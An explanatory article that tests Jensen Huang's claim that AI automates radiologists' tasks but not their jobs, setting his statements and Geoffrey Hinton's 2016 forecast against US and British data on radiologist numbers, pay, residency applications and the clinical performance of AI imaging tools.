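# Jensen Huang's radiologist argument: AI automates tasks, not a job's purpose

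## Hinton's 2016 prediction and Huang's answer to it

Jensen Huang, the founder and chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, uses the radiologist argument to answer the fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will put large numbers of people out of work. He has made it in interviews and at conferences since at least December 2025. He begins with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon be better than radiologists at reading medical images. AI has since spread through radiology, and the number of radiologists has risen. Huang concludes that automating a task can raise demand for the profession that performs it.

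A radiologist is a physician who specialises in medical imaging. Technologists operate the scanners, and the radiologist interprets the resulting X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans and reports the findings to the doctor treating the patient. Radiologists also supervise examinations, discuss results with colleagues and teach trainees, and some carry out procedures guided by live images.

### What Hinton said, and how he revised it

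Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, did much of the early work on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI. He left Google in 2023 to warn the public about the technology and won the Nobel Prize in physics in 2024, according to a doctor writing in The New Republic.

Hinton made the remark in Toronto, at a conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, and the podcast Data Skeptic quotes it. He said a radiologist was "like the coyote that's already over the edge of the cliff", the cartoon animal that has run into the air but not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He called it "just completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, would do better than radiologists because it would get far more experience. He allowed that "it might be ten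 years", but said "we've got plenty of radiologists already". He had said the same at a hospital, where it was badly received, and he repeated the coyote comparison and both time limits to a magazine writer whose profile later appeared on the forum of AuntMinnie, a radiology news site.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected. Writing almost ten years later, he splits the statement into a forecast and a piece of advice. Hinton was well qualified to forecast that AI would take over the reading of images. His advice to stop training radiologists follows from that forecast only if reading images is nearly all that radiologists do, and if hospitals will want roughly the same number of images read however cheap the reading becomes. Hinton had no special knowledge of either matter. He did have a reason to speak early, because medical training takes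 so long. The doctor in The New Republic was an undergraduate in 2016 and was still in the second year of residency, the supervised hospital training that US doctors must complete, in 2024. A student who chose radiology when Hinton spoke would be entering the job market in the late 2020s, after both of his deadlines.

In May 2025, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He also said AI was making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient", as the technology news site The Decoder quotes from the same interview. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he elsewhere put his error at about a factor of three, which would extend his five-year deadline to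 fifteen years, or about 2031.

Hinton conceded the most in *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), a June interview with the podcast Big Technology. He called his 2016 forecast "a bad prediction" and gave two main reasons. He had not allowed for doctors ordering more scans when reading them becomes cheaper. He had also misjudged the job, basing his idea of a radiologist on a former student with a medical degree who did not much like people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists stepping in for a few tricky ones. He said he did not know for sure whether there would then be more radiologists or fewer.

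### The argument step by step

Huang gave the fullest version of his reply in a May 2026 interview, transcribed in the Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI*. Becky Quick of CNBC asked him about a different forecast of Hinton's, a 20 to 30 percent chance that AI ends human existence. Huang said that people who mean to warn the public can end up hurting it, and offered radiology as his "tangible example".

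1. AI reads scans better than people do. Computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, is "completely superhuman at that one narrow task".
2. Radiology departments now use AI in everything they do. On this point, Huang says, the computer scientist was "absolutely right".
3. Reading a scan is only a task. The purpose of the job is to diagnose disease, work with other doctors and make people well.
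4. Faster reading lets a hospital accept more patients and scan each of them more often, so the radiology department earns more money.
5. The hospital therefore hires more radiologists.
6. Other jobs will go the same way, because their purposes are also wider than their tasks. Huang offers himself as a comic proof: all he does at work is type and talk, AI does both superbly, and he works harder than ever.

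The link between more patients and more radiologists is weaker than Huang makes it sound. Extra scans create work for radiologists only if each scan still takes some of a radiologist's time. If AI does all the reading, that time must go to another part of the job, and Huang is vague about which part. If AI only helps with the reading, the hiring is easy to explain, but then AI hasn't automated the task and the example is much weaker evidence for his argument. Huang describes the situation both ways. He says in his April talk at Stanford, in a transcript that Shimabukuro (2026) edited with ChatGPT's help, that every scan is "assisted by AI" and, a few sentences later, that the radiologist's task "was completely automated".

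Huang holds that Hinton's forecast came true and only the conclusion about jobs failed, while Hinton says the forecast was far too early and AI is still on its way to reading most scans. They cannot both be right about the present, and Huang has more at stake because his argument relies on radiology's growth. That growth would support Huang's conclusion if AI was already doing the profession's central task. But if the profession grew because AI had not yet got that far, its growth would tell us little about what happens once AI can do that task.

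A job's purpose can also outlast the profession that serves it, since patients will need diagnoses whether or not radiologists provide them. Gans reports that his book *Prediction Machines* examined Hinton's remark and found five roles left for people in medical imaging, including choosing the image, interpreting the machine's output and overriding it when other information points elsewhere. The book left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill those roles. Gans still thinks the example carries weight, and compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine because their job was at the clearest risk and has survived. The comparison holds only if radiologists have actually been exposed to AI that could replace them.

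### Where Huang has told it

Huang was already distinguishing a job's tasks from its purpose on Joe Rogan's podcast on 3 December 2025. He said that studying the image was "simply a task" that served the diagnosis, according to *Nvidia's CEO says AI adoption will be gradual* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He mistakenly dated Hinton's forecast to about five years earlier, rather than nine. In January 2026 he told the story on the podcast No Priors and again at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He said at Davos that radiologists could now study scans "infinitely fast" and so spend more time with patients, and he extended the point to nurses and their paperwork, according to NVIDIA's *'Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History'*.

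In a March interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Huang said Hinton's warning "scared people from doing this profession" and helped cause a worldwide shortage of radiologists, a claim that can be checked against the training figures. He repeated it at Stanford on 9 April, where he gave Hinton's time limit as ten years and left out the five-year figure. That month he also used radiology in an argument about selling chips to China. After the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared computing power to enriched uranium, Huang answered that such extreme premises frighten people away from useful careers, including radiology. He told the story again in April at the annual conference of the software company Adobe, adding a qualification about demand that his other versions often lack.

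Huang's talk with the investment firm Sequoia Capital probably took place on 1 May 2026. The transcript, *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Building the Dynamo of the Intelligence Age* (2026), is dated 1 May, which was a Friday, and Huang mentions at the end that it is Friday night. A later news report puts the conversation in June. In the talk, he said that computer vision had been superhuman "already 12 years ago", which would be two years before Hinton spoke. He had told Fridman that it reached that level in 2019 or 2020.

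In July, at the start-up investor Y Combinator's Startup School, Huang attributed the extra demand to a "backlog of patients" waiting for care (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs*). In an interview with the news site Axios, he said the number of radiologists had grown by about 20 percent. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic 'complete nonsense'* describes that interview without dating it. It probably took place in mid-2026, because a profile of Huang printed with the Sequoia transcript lists the phrase "complete nonsense" among his remarks from those months.

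By then Huang was also using the example as evidence that people who make alarming forecasts about AI are unreliable. The Decoder reported that he told it in 2026 as a cautionary tale while accusing fellow technology executives of a "god complex". Long (2026) reports in *黄仁勋发声*, on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, that Huang listed failed predictions about AI at the All-In Summit in September and put the radiologists first, ahead of forecasts about code and entry-level jobs. One bad forecast about hospital staffing is weak evidence about the others on that list, because different people made them on different grounds.

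Huang also changes how he describes the job's purpose. He told Rogan and Fridman it was diagnosing disease, and told Patel it was "patient care". At Davos he said that radiologists and nurses alike exist "to care for people" (Markovitz and Akram, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang on how AI is becoming the next great infrastructure build*), and he spoke to Axios of ending suffering. If the purpose is diagnosis, AI could one day achieve most of it. Huang can safely claim that the purpose survives automation if it is caring for people, because that purpose has so little to do with radiology in particular that no advance in image reading could affect it.

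### The "wiped out" quotation

In August 2026, Webull's *Jensen Huang Said AI Could 'Destroy and Eliminate' Jobs in Radiology*, a story from the financial news service Benzinga, reversed Huang's argument by presenting him as warning that AI would wipe out radiology. It quoted him as saying "I advise nobody goes into this field" and contrasted him with the investor Mark Cuban, who had written that there was "no chance" of AI replacing radiologists. According to a note under the story, Benzinga produced part of it with AI tools. Liverance (2026), in *Mark Cuban*, covered Cuban's side of the supposed dispute on 21 August.

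In the Sequoia talk, Huang paraphrases Hinton's advice against entering radiology. In the *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Building the Dynamo of the Intelligence Age* transcript, he introduces "one of the world's leading computer scientists", who wanted to warn everybody about AI, and begins the next sentence with "He said". The "I" who gives the advice is therefore Hinton. Huang then says that both demand for radiology and the number of radiologists rose. The Milken Institute transcript has the same passage with quotation marks around the computer scientist's supposed words, so the attribution is clear. Only the remarks about superhuman computer vision in the Benzinga story are Huang's own view.

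Huang is slightly to blame, because his paraphrase of Hinton is harsher than the original. In Toronto, Hinton did not say radiology would be the first job to go, and "wiped out" is Huang's phrase. Huang and Cuban were not quarreling. Cuban concluded that every radiologist will use AI and none will lose the job to it, which is close to what Huang had been saying since December.

### What Huang concedes

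Huang accepts that AI will eliminate some jobs. "If your job is just to chop vegetables, Cuisinart's gonna replace you," he told Rogan, meaning the food processor. He told Fridman that people whose job *is* the task should expect severe disruption, and at Stanford he said much the same about work where the circumstances never change. At Milken his example was the person who answers a restaurant's telephone, though he immediately suggested that this person could look after the customers in the room instead. He added that "some jobs will be eliminated". In the Axios interview he granted that call-centre work was "very likely to be highly automated".

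Huang made a more fundamental concession at Milken. If the work people want done today is all they will ever want, he said, "then I'll concede", and automation will make more and more people unemployed. He thinks that premise is absurd because there is so much suffering left to relieve. But he is considering humanity's total demand, while a profession depends on demand for its own services. People may want endless cures but only a limited number of restaurant bookings. TechRadar's *'You have to separate the task from the purpose of the job'* (2026), reporting on the Adobe conference, gives a narrower and better condition, that a job's prospects depend on whether demand for its purpose can grow and whether human judgement stays central to it.

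Put that way, Huang's position is close to Hinton's present one. Hinton also says that demand for scans has grown and that radiologists will keep other work, and he also expects AI to take over call centres. They still disagree about how many jobs are like the radiologist's rather than the call-centre worker's.

Nvidia sells the chips that run much of the world's AI, so Huang benefits if the public and legislators are relaxed about the technology. That is a good reason to check his claims, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. The number of working radiologists doesn't depend on who cites it, and Hinton, who left Google to warn about AI, now gives rising demand for scans as the first reason his own forecast failed.

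## Radiologist numbers, pay and training since 2016

The United States has more radiologists than when Hinton spoke, as Huang says. Published counts vary, but all show less growth than the 20 percent Huang gave Axios. The number of radiologists has also grown only a little faster than the population. Data on pay and job advertisements support Huang better than the headcount does, but neither links the demand for radiologists to AI.

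### How many radiologists there are

Ajay Malhotra and colleagues at Yale found that the number of practising radiologists rose 12 percent, from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. That is about 10 percent in ten years, a figure some commentators quote. The US population grew nearly as fast, so the number of radiologists per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5.

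A research institute of the American College of Radiology, the profession's US body, found faster growth, with the number of radiologists rising 17.3 percent from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. It was studying mergers of medical practices and counted only radiologists affiliated with a practice, which probably explains why its total is lower than Yale's. Its later starting year may explain some of the faster growth, since the radiology job market was poor in the early 2010s. By contrast, Patient Safety Learning's *Hospitals grapple with radiologist shortage* cites the Association of American Medical Colleges for a 1 percent drop in active radiologists from 2007 to 2021. That figure covers "radiology and diagnostic radiology" and probably misses doctors listed under subspecialties.

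Some hospitals have increased their radiologist numbers much faster. The May 2025 *New York Times* article in which Hinton revised his forecast reported that the Mayo Clinic had 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. But a famous hospital can hire radiologists from neighbouring hospitals, which does not increase the national total.

None of the national counts starts in 2016, and they include hardly anyone who chose radiology after Hinton's warning, because training takes so long. Even a student in the final year of medical school at the time of the warning would not have started work as a radiologist until 2022 or 2023. Growth up to then depends on how many people chose radiology before the warning and how many radiologists have left since.

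### The projections to 2055

*Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055*, a paper by Christensen, Parikh and colleagues (2025) in the Journal of the American College of Radiology, starts with the 37,482 radiologists enrolled in 2023 to treat patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. It subtracts those likely to leave, using departure rates from 2014 to 2023, and adds new entrants from residency. It forecasts that the total will grow by 25.7 percent to 47,119 in 2055 if the number of training places stays at its 2024 level, or by 40.3 percent to 52,591 if places keep increasing.

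The 25.7 percent rise over 32 years averages about 0.7 percent a year, less than half the pace of 2014 to 2023. Comparing the 47,119 with the 36,024 from the study of practices would wrongly give a rise of about 31 percent, because the two figures come from different counts.

This projection of supply estimates how many radiologists there will be if doctors keep training and leaving at given rates. It does not account for AI or for how many radiologists hospitals will want. The same team's separate study of demand, *Projected US Imaging Utilization, 2025 to 2055* (2025), projects that imaging will rise by 16.9 to 26.9 percent, depending on the type of scan, if use per person stays at its current level. If recent trends in use per person continue to 2030, the projections range from a 5.6 percent fall to a 45.2 percent rise, according to HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to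 Persist to 2055* (2025). Because the number of scans alone is so uncertain, neither paper can establish whether AI will leave radiologists short of work.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that forecasts employment by occupation, expects much less growth. It projects that radiologist jobs will rise 2.7 percent, from 28,200 in 2024 to 29,000 in 2034, according to the copy of its figures on the jobs site Singulariki. The bureau's total is lower than those drawn from lists of doctors because it estimates jobs largely from surveys of employers. Its *Employment Projections — 2024−2034* (2025) gives growth of 3.1 percent for all occupations and 8.4 percent for healthcare and social assistance, so radiology is projected to grow slightly slower than the average for all occupations and much slower than its industry. The bureau's newer *Employment Projections* (2026) runs to 2035.

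### Why headcount says little about demand

Hospitals can't hire radiologists who haven't completed a residency, and public funding limits the number of places. Congress capped the residency positions Medicare funds at their 1996 level, as *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage* explains, so a hospital over its cap must fund extra trainees some other way. Because the caps apply to whole hospitals, a radiology department that wants more residents competes with surgery and every other department for the funded places, according to the American College of Radiology.

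The number of training places has still increased. The often-quoted 2025 record of 1,208 covers only diagnostic radiology, with 151 places that begin in the first year after medical school and 1,057 that begin in the second. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* incorrectly describes it as covering all radiology specialties. The 2026 total was 1,239, another record, based on figures in AuntMinnie (2026). Including interventional radiology, in which doctors use imaging to guide procedures, the 2025 total was 1,451, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025). Radiology places rose 66 percent from 2002 to 2025, compared with 89 percent for all specialties together, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* (2026).

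Extra training places take years to add radiologists to the workforce, and departures offset many of them. The American College of Radiology reports that the share of radiologists leaving each year rose from 1.1 percent in 2014 to 2.5 percent in 2022, with most of the increase coming before the pandemic. At 2.5 percent, a profession of about 37,000 loses more than 900 radiologists a year, so roughly two-thirds of today's training places go to replacing them.

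The headcount therefore mostly reflects decisions about funding and retirement. If hospitals wanted a fifth more radiologists, the number could hardly change for five years, and if they wanted fewer, it could keep rising for some time as residents already in training qualified. The number of radiologists would have grown by about this much whether AI had raised demand or slightly reduced it, although Huang treats the growth as a response to demand that AI created. When supply can't respond quickly, a change in demand first affects pay and the number of unfilled posts.

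### Pay and vacancies

Pay has risen fast. The two figures quoted for 2025 come from consecutive editions of an annual survey by the medical news site Medscape. The April 2025 report gave $520,000. In July, Medscape corrected this to $526,000 and moved radiology from second to third among the best-paid specialties (Radiology Business, *Medscape drops radiology to 3rd highest paid specialty*, 2025). The $571,000 figure comes from the 2026 report, for which Medscape surveyed doctors in the last months of 2025 (Stempniak, *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*). The doctors' network Doximity had already published almost the same average, $571,749, for 2024 (Allegretto, *Doximity*, 2025).

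Only about 177 radiologists answered the later Medscape survey, so the 9 percent rise in one year is uncertain. Doximity's larger survey also found a rise, with radiologists' pay up 6.6 percent in 2025 to $609,684 and all physicians' pay up 2 percent, according to AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics median for May 2025, as reproduced by the pay site WageDex, is much lower at $420,860. A few very high earners can raise an average without raising the median, and Medscape also counts bonuses and profit-sharing, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology rises to the No. 3 highest paid specialty, surpassing cardiology*.

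The longer trend is more convincing. Medscape's average for radiologist pay was about $350,000 in 2011 and still only $351,000 in 2015 (quoted in Shi, 2015, *May the Match Be Ever In Your Favor*). It has since risen by 63 percent, well ahead of inflation. Scarcity is the obvious explanation, but some of the rise must be payment for extra work, because the number of scans has grown faster than the number of people reading them. A radiologist who reads more scans can earn more even if the fee for each one falls.

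Job advertisements show a similar trend. The college's job board carried 500 posts in May 2017 and 900 in October 2018, according to AuntMinnie's *Why the sizzling radiologist job market will stay hot*, and *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage* later reported 1,930. Advertisements are a rough measure because one vacancy can stay up for months, but that is unlikely to account for a nearly fourfold increase. In a 2023 survey, 69 percent of radiologists said their organisation was understaffed, up from 67 percent a year earlier, according to Radiology Business' *‘Understaffing is ubiquitous’ in radiology, according to new ACR/RBMA workforce survey*.

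Britain also has a shortage of radiologists, but more scans there have not reliably led to more hiring. *The role of AI in mitigating the impact of radiologist shortages* puts workforce growth at about 3 percent a year and demand growth at more than 5 percent. Yet 36 percent of National Health Service radiology departments had a freeze on hiring radiologists in 2025, up from 19 percent in 2024, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR releases latest data on workforce*. Extra scans can pay for extra radiologists, as Huang supposes, where hospitals bill for each scan, but a department on a fixed public budget may end up with a longer queue instead.

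The United States is also short of imaging technologists. A 2025 survey of imaging managers found 19.4 percent of CT posts vacant, the highest rate on record, and 17.4 percent of MRI posts, though vacancy rates for most other kinds of imaging had improved since 2023 (AuntMinnie's *ASRT survey shows vacancy rates still high among imaging departments*). Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, a commentary co-written with Patrick O'Donnell, estimates that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than a labour market of its size should have. Both men run training schemes and have an interest in the shortage. The shortage is real, but Hinton's forecast was about radiologists. Too few technologists does limit how far faster reading can increase the number of scans, because someone still has to scan each patient.

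### Why doctors order more scans

Much of the demand is unrelated to AI. In the Journal of the American College of Radiology projections, population growth accounts for 73 to 88 percent of the increase in imaging and ageing for the remaining 12 to 27 percent. Older people use imaging at least twice as much as everyone else, according to Issue Number One, a student journalism site at the City University of New York.

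Doctors' habits also matter. Eric Christensen, who led the projections, told the same site that a scan can be "kind of a diagnostic shortcut" for an emergency doctor with no time for a full examination. Doctors also order scans to protect themselves from lawsuits. The American College of Radiology's *No One Thing* cites a 1970 article on the "Manpower Shortage in Radiology" that already blamed physicians' wish for a guarantee that they had missed nothing.

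There is less evidence that wider insurance coverage has added to demand. Vault, a careers guide, lists it as a cause but gives no figures. The type of insurance does make a difference. People on traditional Medicare average 0.70 CT scans each, compared with 0.40 for those on Medicare Advantage, the version run by private insurers. But patients are moving to the private plans, and this shift holds down the amount of imaging.

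None of these workforce studies isolates the effect of AI on hiring. To do that, a researcher would have to compare scans, staff and pay over time at hospitals that adopted AI early and at similar hospitals that didn't. The national figures show that AI hasn't cut demand for radiologists by more than everything else has raised it. They are equally compatible with AI adding to demand, as Huang believes, and with AI making little difference so far.

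### Did Hinton's warning cause the shortage?

Huang is wrong about the timing, at least for the United States, when he claims that Hinton's warning helped cause a shortage. Job advertisements were rising by May 2017, years before anyone who abandoned radiology because of the warning could have qualified.

The application figures don't fit either. US medical students apply for residency through the Match, a national system that pairs applicants with places each March. The table covers diagnostic programmes that begin in the second year after medical school, which provide most of the places. The figures for 2018 and 2019 come from *2019 Match Data* (2019), a thread on a student forum, so they are less reliable than the others.

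| Match year | Applicants | Places | Applicants per place | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 1,543 | 944 | 1.63 | Shi |
| 2015 | 1,141 | 999 | 1.14 | Shi |
| 2018 | 1,603 | 944 | 1.70 | *2019 Match Data* |
| 2019 | 1,520 | 965 | 1.58 | *2019 Match Data* |
| 2023 | 2,014 | 1,006 | 2.00 | Radiology Business, AuntMinnie |
| 2024 | 1,880 | 1,017 | 1.85 | Radiology Business, AuntMinnie |
| 2025 | 1,759 | 1,057 | 1.66 | Radiology Business, AuntMinnie |
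| 2026 | 1,741 | 1,083 | 1.61 | AuntMinnie |

Interest in radiology residencies had already slumped before Hinton's remark. In 2015 nearly 14 percent of radiology residency places went unfilled in the main Match. Shi, then a new resident, blamed a weak job market and gloomy talk about the specialty's future, including a rumour that "machines are going to take over". *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates*, by Futela, Malhotra and colleagues, found that competition for places increased sharply between 2016 and 2018, when Hinton's remark might have been expected to deter the most applicants, and followed no consistent trend afterwards. The radiologist Francis Deng estimated that only 67 percent of applicants won a place in 2023.

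Fear of AI puts some students off radiology. In São Paulo, *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* found that 11 of 26 students who had considered radiology had dropped the idea because of AI. A larger survey, *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, found that 9.6 percent of 281 students would change their choice of specialty because of AI and another 34 percent might. These surveys covered AI in general, so they don't show the effect of one remark by Hinton, and perhaps even more students would have applied without it. But students who turn away reduce the supply of radiologists only if training places stay empty, and in 2023 US programmes filled every diagnostic radiology place.

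Huang's claim may fit the present better. Applications have fallen since 2023, and Deng told Radiology Business that one reason may be students' uncertainty about AI, made worse by newer models that handle both images and text. Deng also thought that fierce competition in earlier years had discouraged weaker candidates. The match rate had recovered to 81 percent by 2025. In 2026 programmes left 25 of their 1,239 diagnostic places unfilled in the main Match, up from 19 the year before. That is still very few, and programmes can usually fill leftover places within days from applicants who missed out elsewhere.

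## How much of a radiologist's work AI does

AI has not taken over reading scans, so radiology's growth only weakly supports Huang's conclusion. In the United Kingdom, three-quarters of radiology departments used AI in 2025, yet consultants, the senior specialists, still spent 48 percent of their time interpreting and reporting on scans, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. Figures for the United States are less complete, but US rules on safety, payment and liability also keep physicians reading scans. AI is very good at detecting some abnormalities, but Huang greatly overstates its role when he claims that it is "completely superhuman" at reading scans and used in everything radiology departments do.

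### What the tools do

Huang calls reading a scan one narrow task, but most of the AI tools on sale do only part of it. Mousa explains that most look for a single finding in a single type of image. One tool may check a chest CT for lung nodules and another may check it for broken ribs, while a radiologist looks for both and for anything else that seems wrong. A department would need dozens of tools to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Platforms can run many tools together, but they produce a list of separate answers instead of a description of the whole image. About 60 percent of the models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of US imaging. Few products cover the spine, the thyroid or the blood vessels.

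*The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell medical devices, listed 1,614 AI devices in September 2026, 1,230 of them for radiology. The list is a poor guide to how much reading AI does, although supporters of AI often cite it. Robert Ochs, an FDA official quoted by Allyn, said the radiology devices include software that helps to interpret images, but also software that measures structures in them, helps staff take them or sorts the queue.

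AI tools for radiology are becoming broader. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that in September the FDA cleared a tool that marks suspected abnormalities across the chest. The tool uses a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many purposes. Software that drafts the radiologist's report would come even closer to doing the reading. The FDA has given "breakthrough" status to two such products, one from Aidoc (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026) and one from Harrison.ai (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). That status speeds up the FDA's review but doesn't allow a company to sell the product.

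Mesko reports that, as of September, the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI or a large language model. General-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT therefore have no authorised role in reading US scans, even if they could do it well. The clinical studies described below tested older and narrower software, so they don't show how good the best AI of late 2026 is.

### How many radiologists use AI

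Estimates of the share of US radiologists who use AI range from under a third to about half. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate of 48 percent, while Issue Number One says that around 30 percent used AI in their routine work in 2025. In 2026 Rishi Seth, a radiologist who works for the software company Rad AI, estimated that roughly half used it "in some capacity" (*Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*). These figures show no clear growth, and they probably differ because the surveys count different things. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* covers a survey of 215 breast-imaging specialists, about 47 percent of whom had adopted AI to detect cancer.

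Over 80 percent of US physicians across all specialties use AI at work, but mostly to write notes and summarise documents rather than to read scans, according to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). In a network of 20 centres described by Antonopoulos, 91 percent of radiologists had used AI tools, which processed nearly 400,000 imaging studies between January 2021 and June 2025. If that count is complete, the tools processed about 12 studies per centre per day. By comparison, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the former emergency radiologist Jeff Chang used to read 150 to 200 studies in one night shift.

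Huang's claim that AI is everywhere in radiology is also untrue in Britain, where a quarter of departments use no AI and only 58 percent use it to help interpret images.

### How well AI reads scans

The word "superhuman" has some basis. The model CheXNet, released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and companies have since built models that beat radiologists in tests on hundreds of diseases. But developers usually test on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis, which doctors also find easiest. Mousa reports that a tool's accuracy can fall on data from other hospitals, where the scanners and record-keeping may differ, by up to 20 percentage points in the worst case. Of the models in 2024 whose makers said how many sites they had tested, 38 percent had been tested on data from only one hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a tool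 that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

Few developers have run trials of whether their tools help patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, one that follows patients from the start. For radiology tools, the share was 0.3 percent, a co-author told AuntMinnie (*Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*). An untested tool may work well, and a search of registers can miss trials, but this is too little evidence to support a claim as strong as Huang's.

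Mammography, the X-ray examination for breast cancer, shows that software can do well in trials without helping in clinics. The FDA approved an early form of computer-aided detection in 1998 after trials in which radiologists did better with the software. Medicare began paying extra for its use in 2001, and by 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74 percent of US mammograms. A study of 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002 found that doctors at the seven clinics that adopted the software did 20 percent more biopsies but detected no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

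Part of the problem was how people responded to the software. In a 2004 trial, 20 breast-screening specialists reading with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a second group reading the same films without prompts found 68 percent. The gap was widest where the software had missed the cancer, so the specialists may have taken the lack of a prompt as reassurance. Knowable Magazine calls this automation complacency. Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a tool that is right. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 2 of 65 radiologists said they trusted a brain-bleed detector when it contradicted their first impression, so the tool would rarely change a diagnosis.

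Newer AI has done much better in breast screening than the crude mammography software of the 1990s. In a Swedish trial of 80,000 women, one radiologist with AI found 20 percent more cancers than two radiologists without it, according to initial results in Medical Brief's *Will AI replace radiologists, or make them even better?*. The AI also cut the radiologists' workload by 44 percent, which is the best evidence that it can save a large amount of reading time without missing more cancers. But the saving came from replacing the second radiologist, whom European screening programmes use as a check. US clinics normally have one radiologist read each mammogram, so they have no second reader to replace.

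### Whether AI has reduced the workload

Outside trials, there is little evidence that AI reduces radiologists' workloads. Among British departments that use AI to interpret images, 13 percent told the Royal College of Radiologists that it had reduced their workload and 15 percent that it had increased it. Most saw no change. AI helped most with drafting reports, where 24 percent of users said it reduced their workload, but only 11 percent of departments use it for that. The college concludes in *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* that AI "is not yet reducing radiologists' workloads overall". The heads of department who answered gave their impressions and did not time anyone's work, and some of the tools were new.

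Radiologists who use the tools say that each alert is one more thing to check and that they must often explain in the report why they disagree with it. Curtis Langlotz, who runs a centre for AI in medical imaging at Stanford, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage software can slow radiology down for this reason. Andrew Moriarity, a Michigan radiologist who calls himself an optimist about AI, told Issue Number One that he makes more decisions every day because of it.

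The clearest claim of time saved in everyday US practice concerns writing reports. Chang co-founded Rad AI, whose software writes the conclusions of radiology reports after the radiologist has read the scan. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, it saves a radiologist close to an hour a shift. That is the company's estimate of its own product, but it fits the British finding that AI helps most with drafting.

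### How much of the job is reading

Huang is right that radiologists do more than read images. The figure people usually quote comes from a 2012 study that followed staff radiologists at three hospitals and found that they spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent more time on other duties, such as deciding how to carry out the scans that doctors order.

A reader of Mousa's article objected that hospital staff are no longer typical, because many radiologists now work from home, read scans all day and hardly speak to patients or other doctors. The British census gives this objection some support. It counts 654 consultants, about 10 percent of the total, who work mainly for teleradiology companies, which report on scans remotely. That is more than double the number five years earlier. About three in ten National Health Service consultants also do such work part-time.

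According to the census, which is the newer study, British consultants spend an estimated 48 percent of their time on reporting (31 percent alone and 17 percent with trainees present), 16 percent on meetings where specialists discuss patients' cases, and 10 percent on advising other doctors and checking requests for scans. These are averages, and the Royal College of Radiologists warns that individual workloads vary widely. The two studies cover different countries and may define reading differently, so they don't show that reading has grown from 36 to 48 percent of the job.

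Even using the lower figure, if AI did all the reporting and nothing else changed, British hospitals could manage the remaining work with about half as many consultants. The other work would have to roughly double to keep all the current consultants busy. Some of it might shrink as well, because doctors consult a radiologist partly as the person who has read the scan.

### What keeps a physician in the process

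The FDA requires more of autonomous AI than of assistive AI. With assistive AI, a licensed physician must still read the scan and sign the report, and the maker need only show that the software performs as well as a tool already on the market. Autonomous AI works without a physician reading the image, so a hidden fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Its maker must also prove that the software will reject images it can't handle. IDx-DR, one of the few autonomous products the FDA has cleared, checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. It can be used only for adults who haven't already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and it must stop and refer the patient to a specialist if the picture is poor.

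In 2022, European regulators approved software from the company Oxipit that reports on healthy-looking chest X-rays by itself, according to Medical Brief. Seth wrote in 2026 that current systems in the United States are approved only to support a physician's decision.

Even with FDA clearance, hospitals would have a financial reason to keep physicians reading scans. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poorer Americans, and Medicare pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read. A hospital that let AI read alone would lose that income for every patient these programmes cover, and could be worse off financially even if the software cost nothing.

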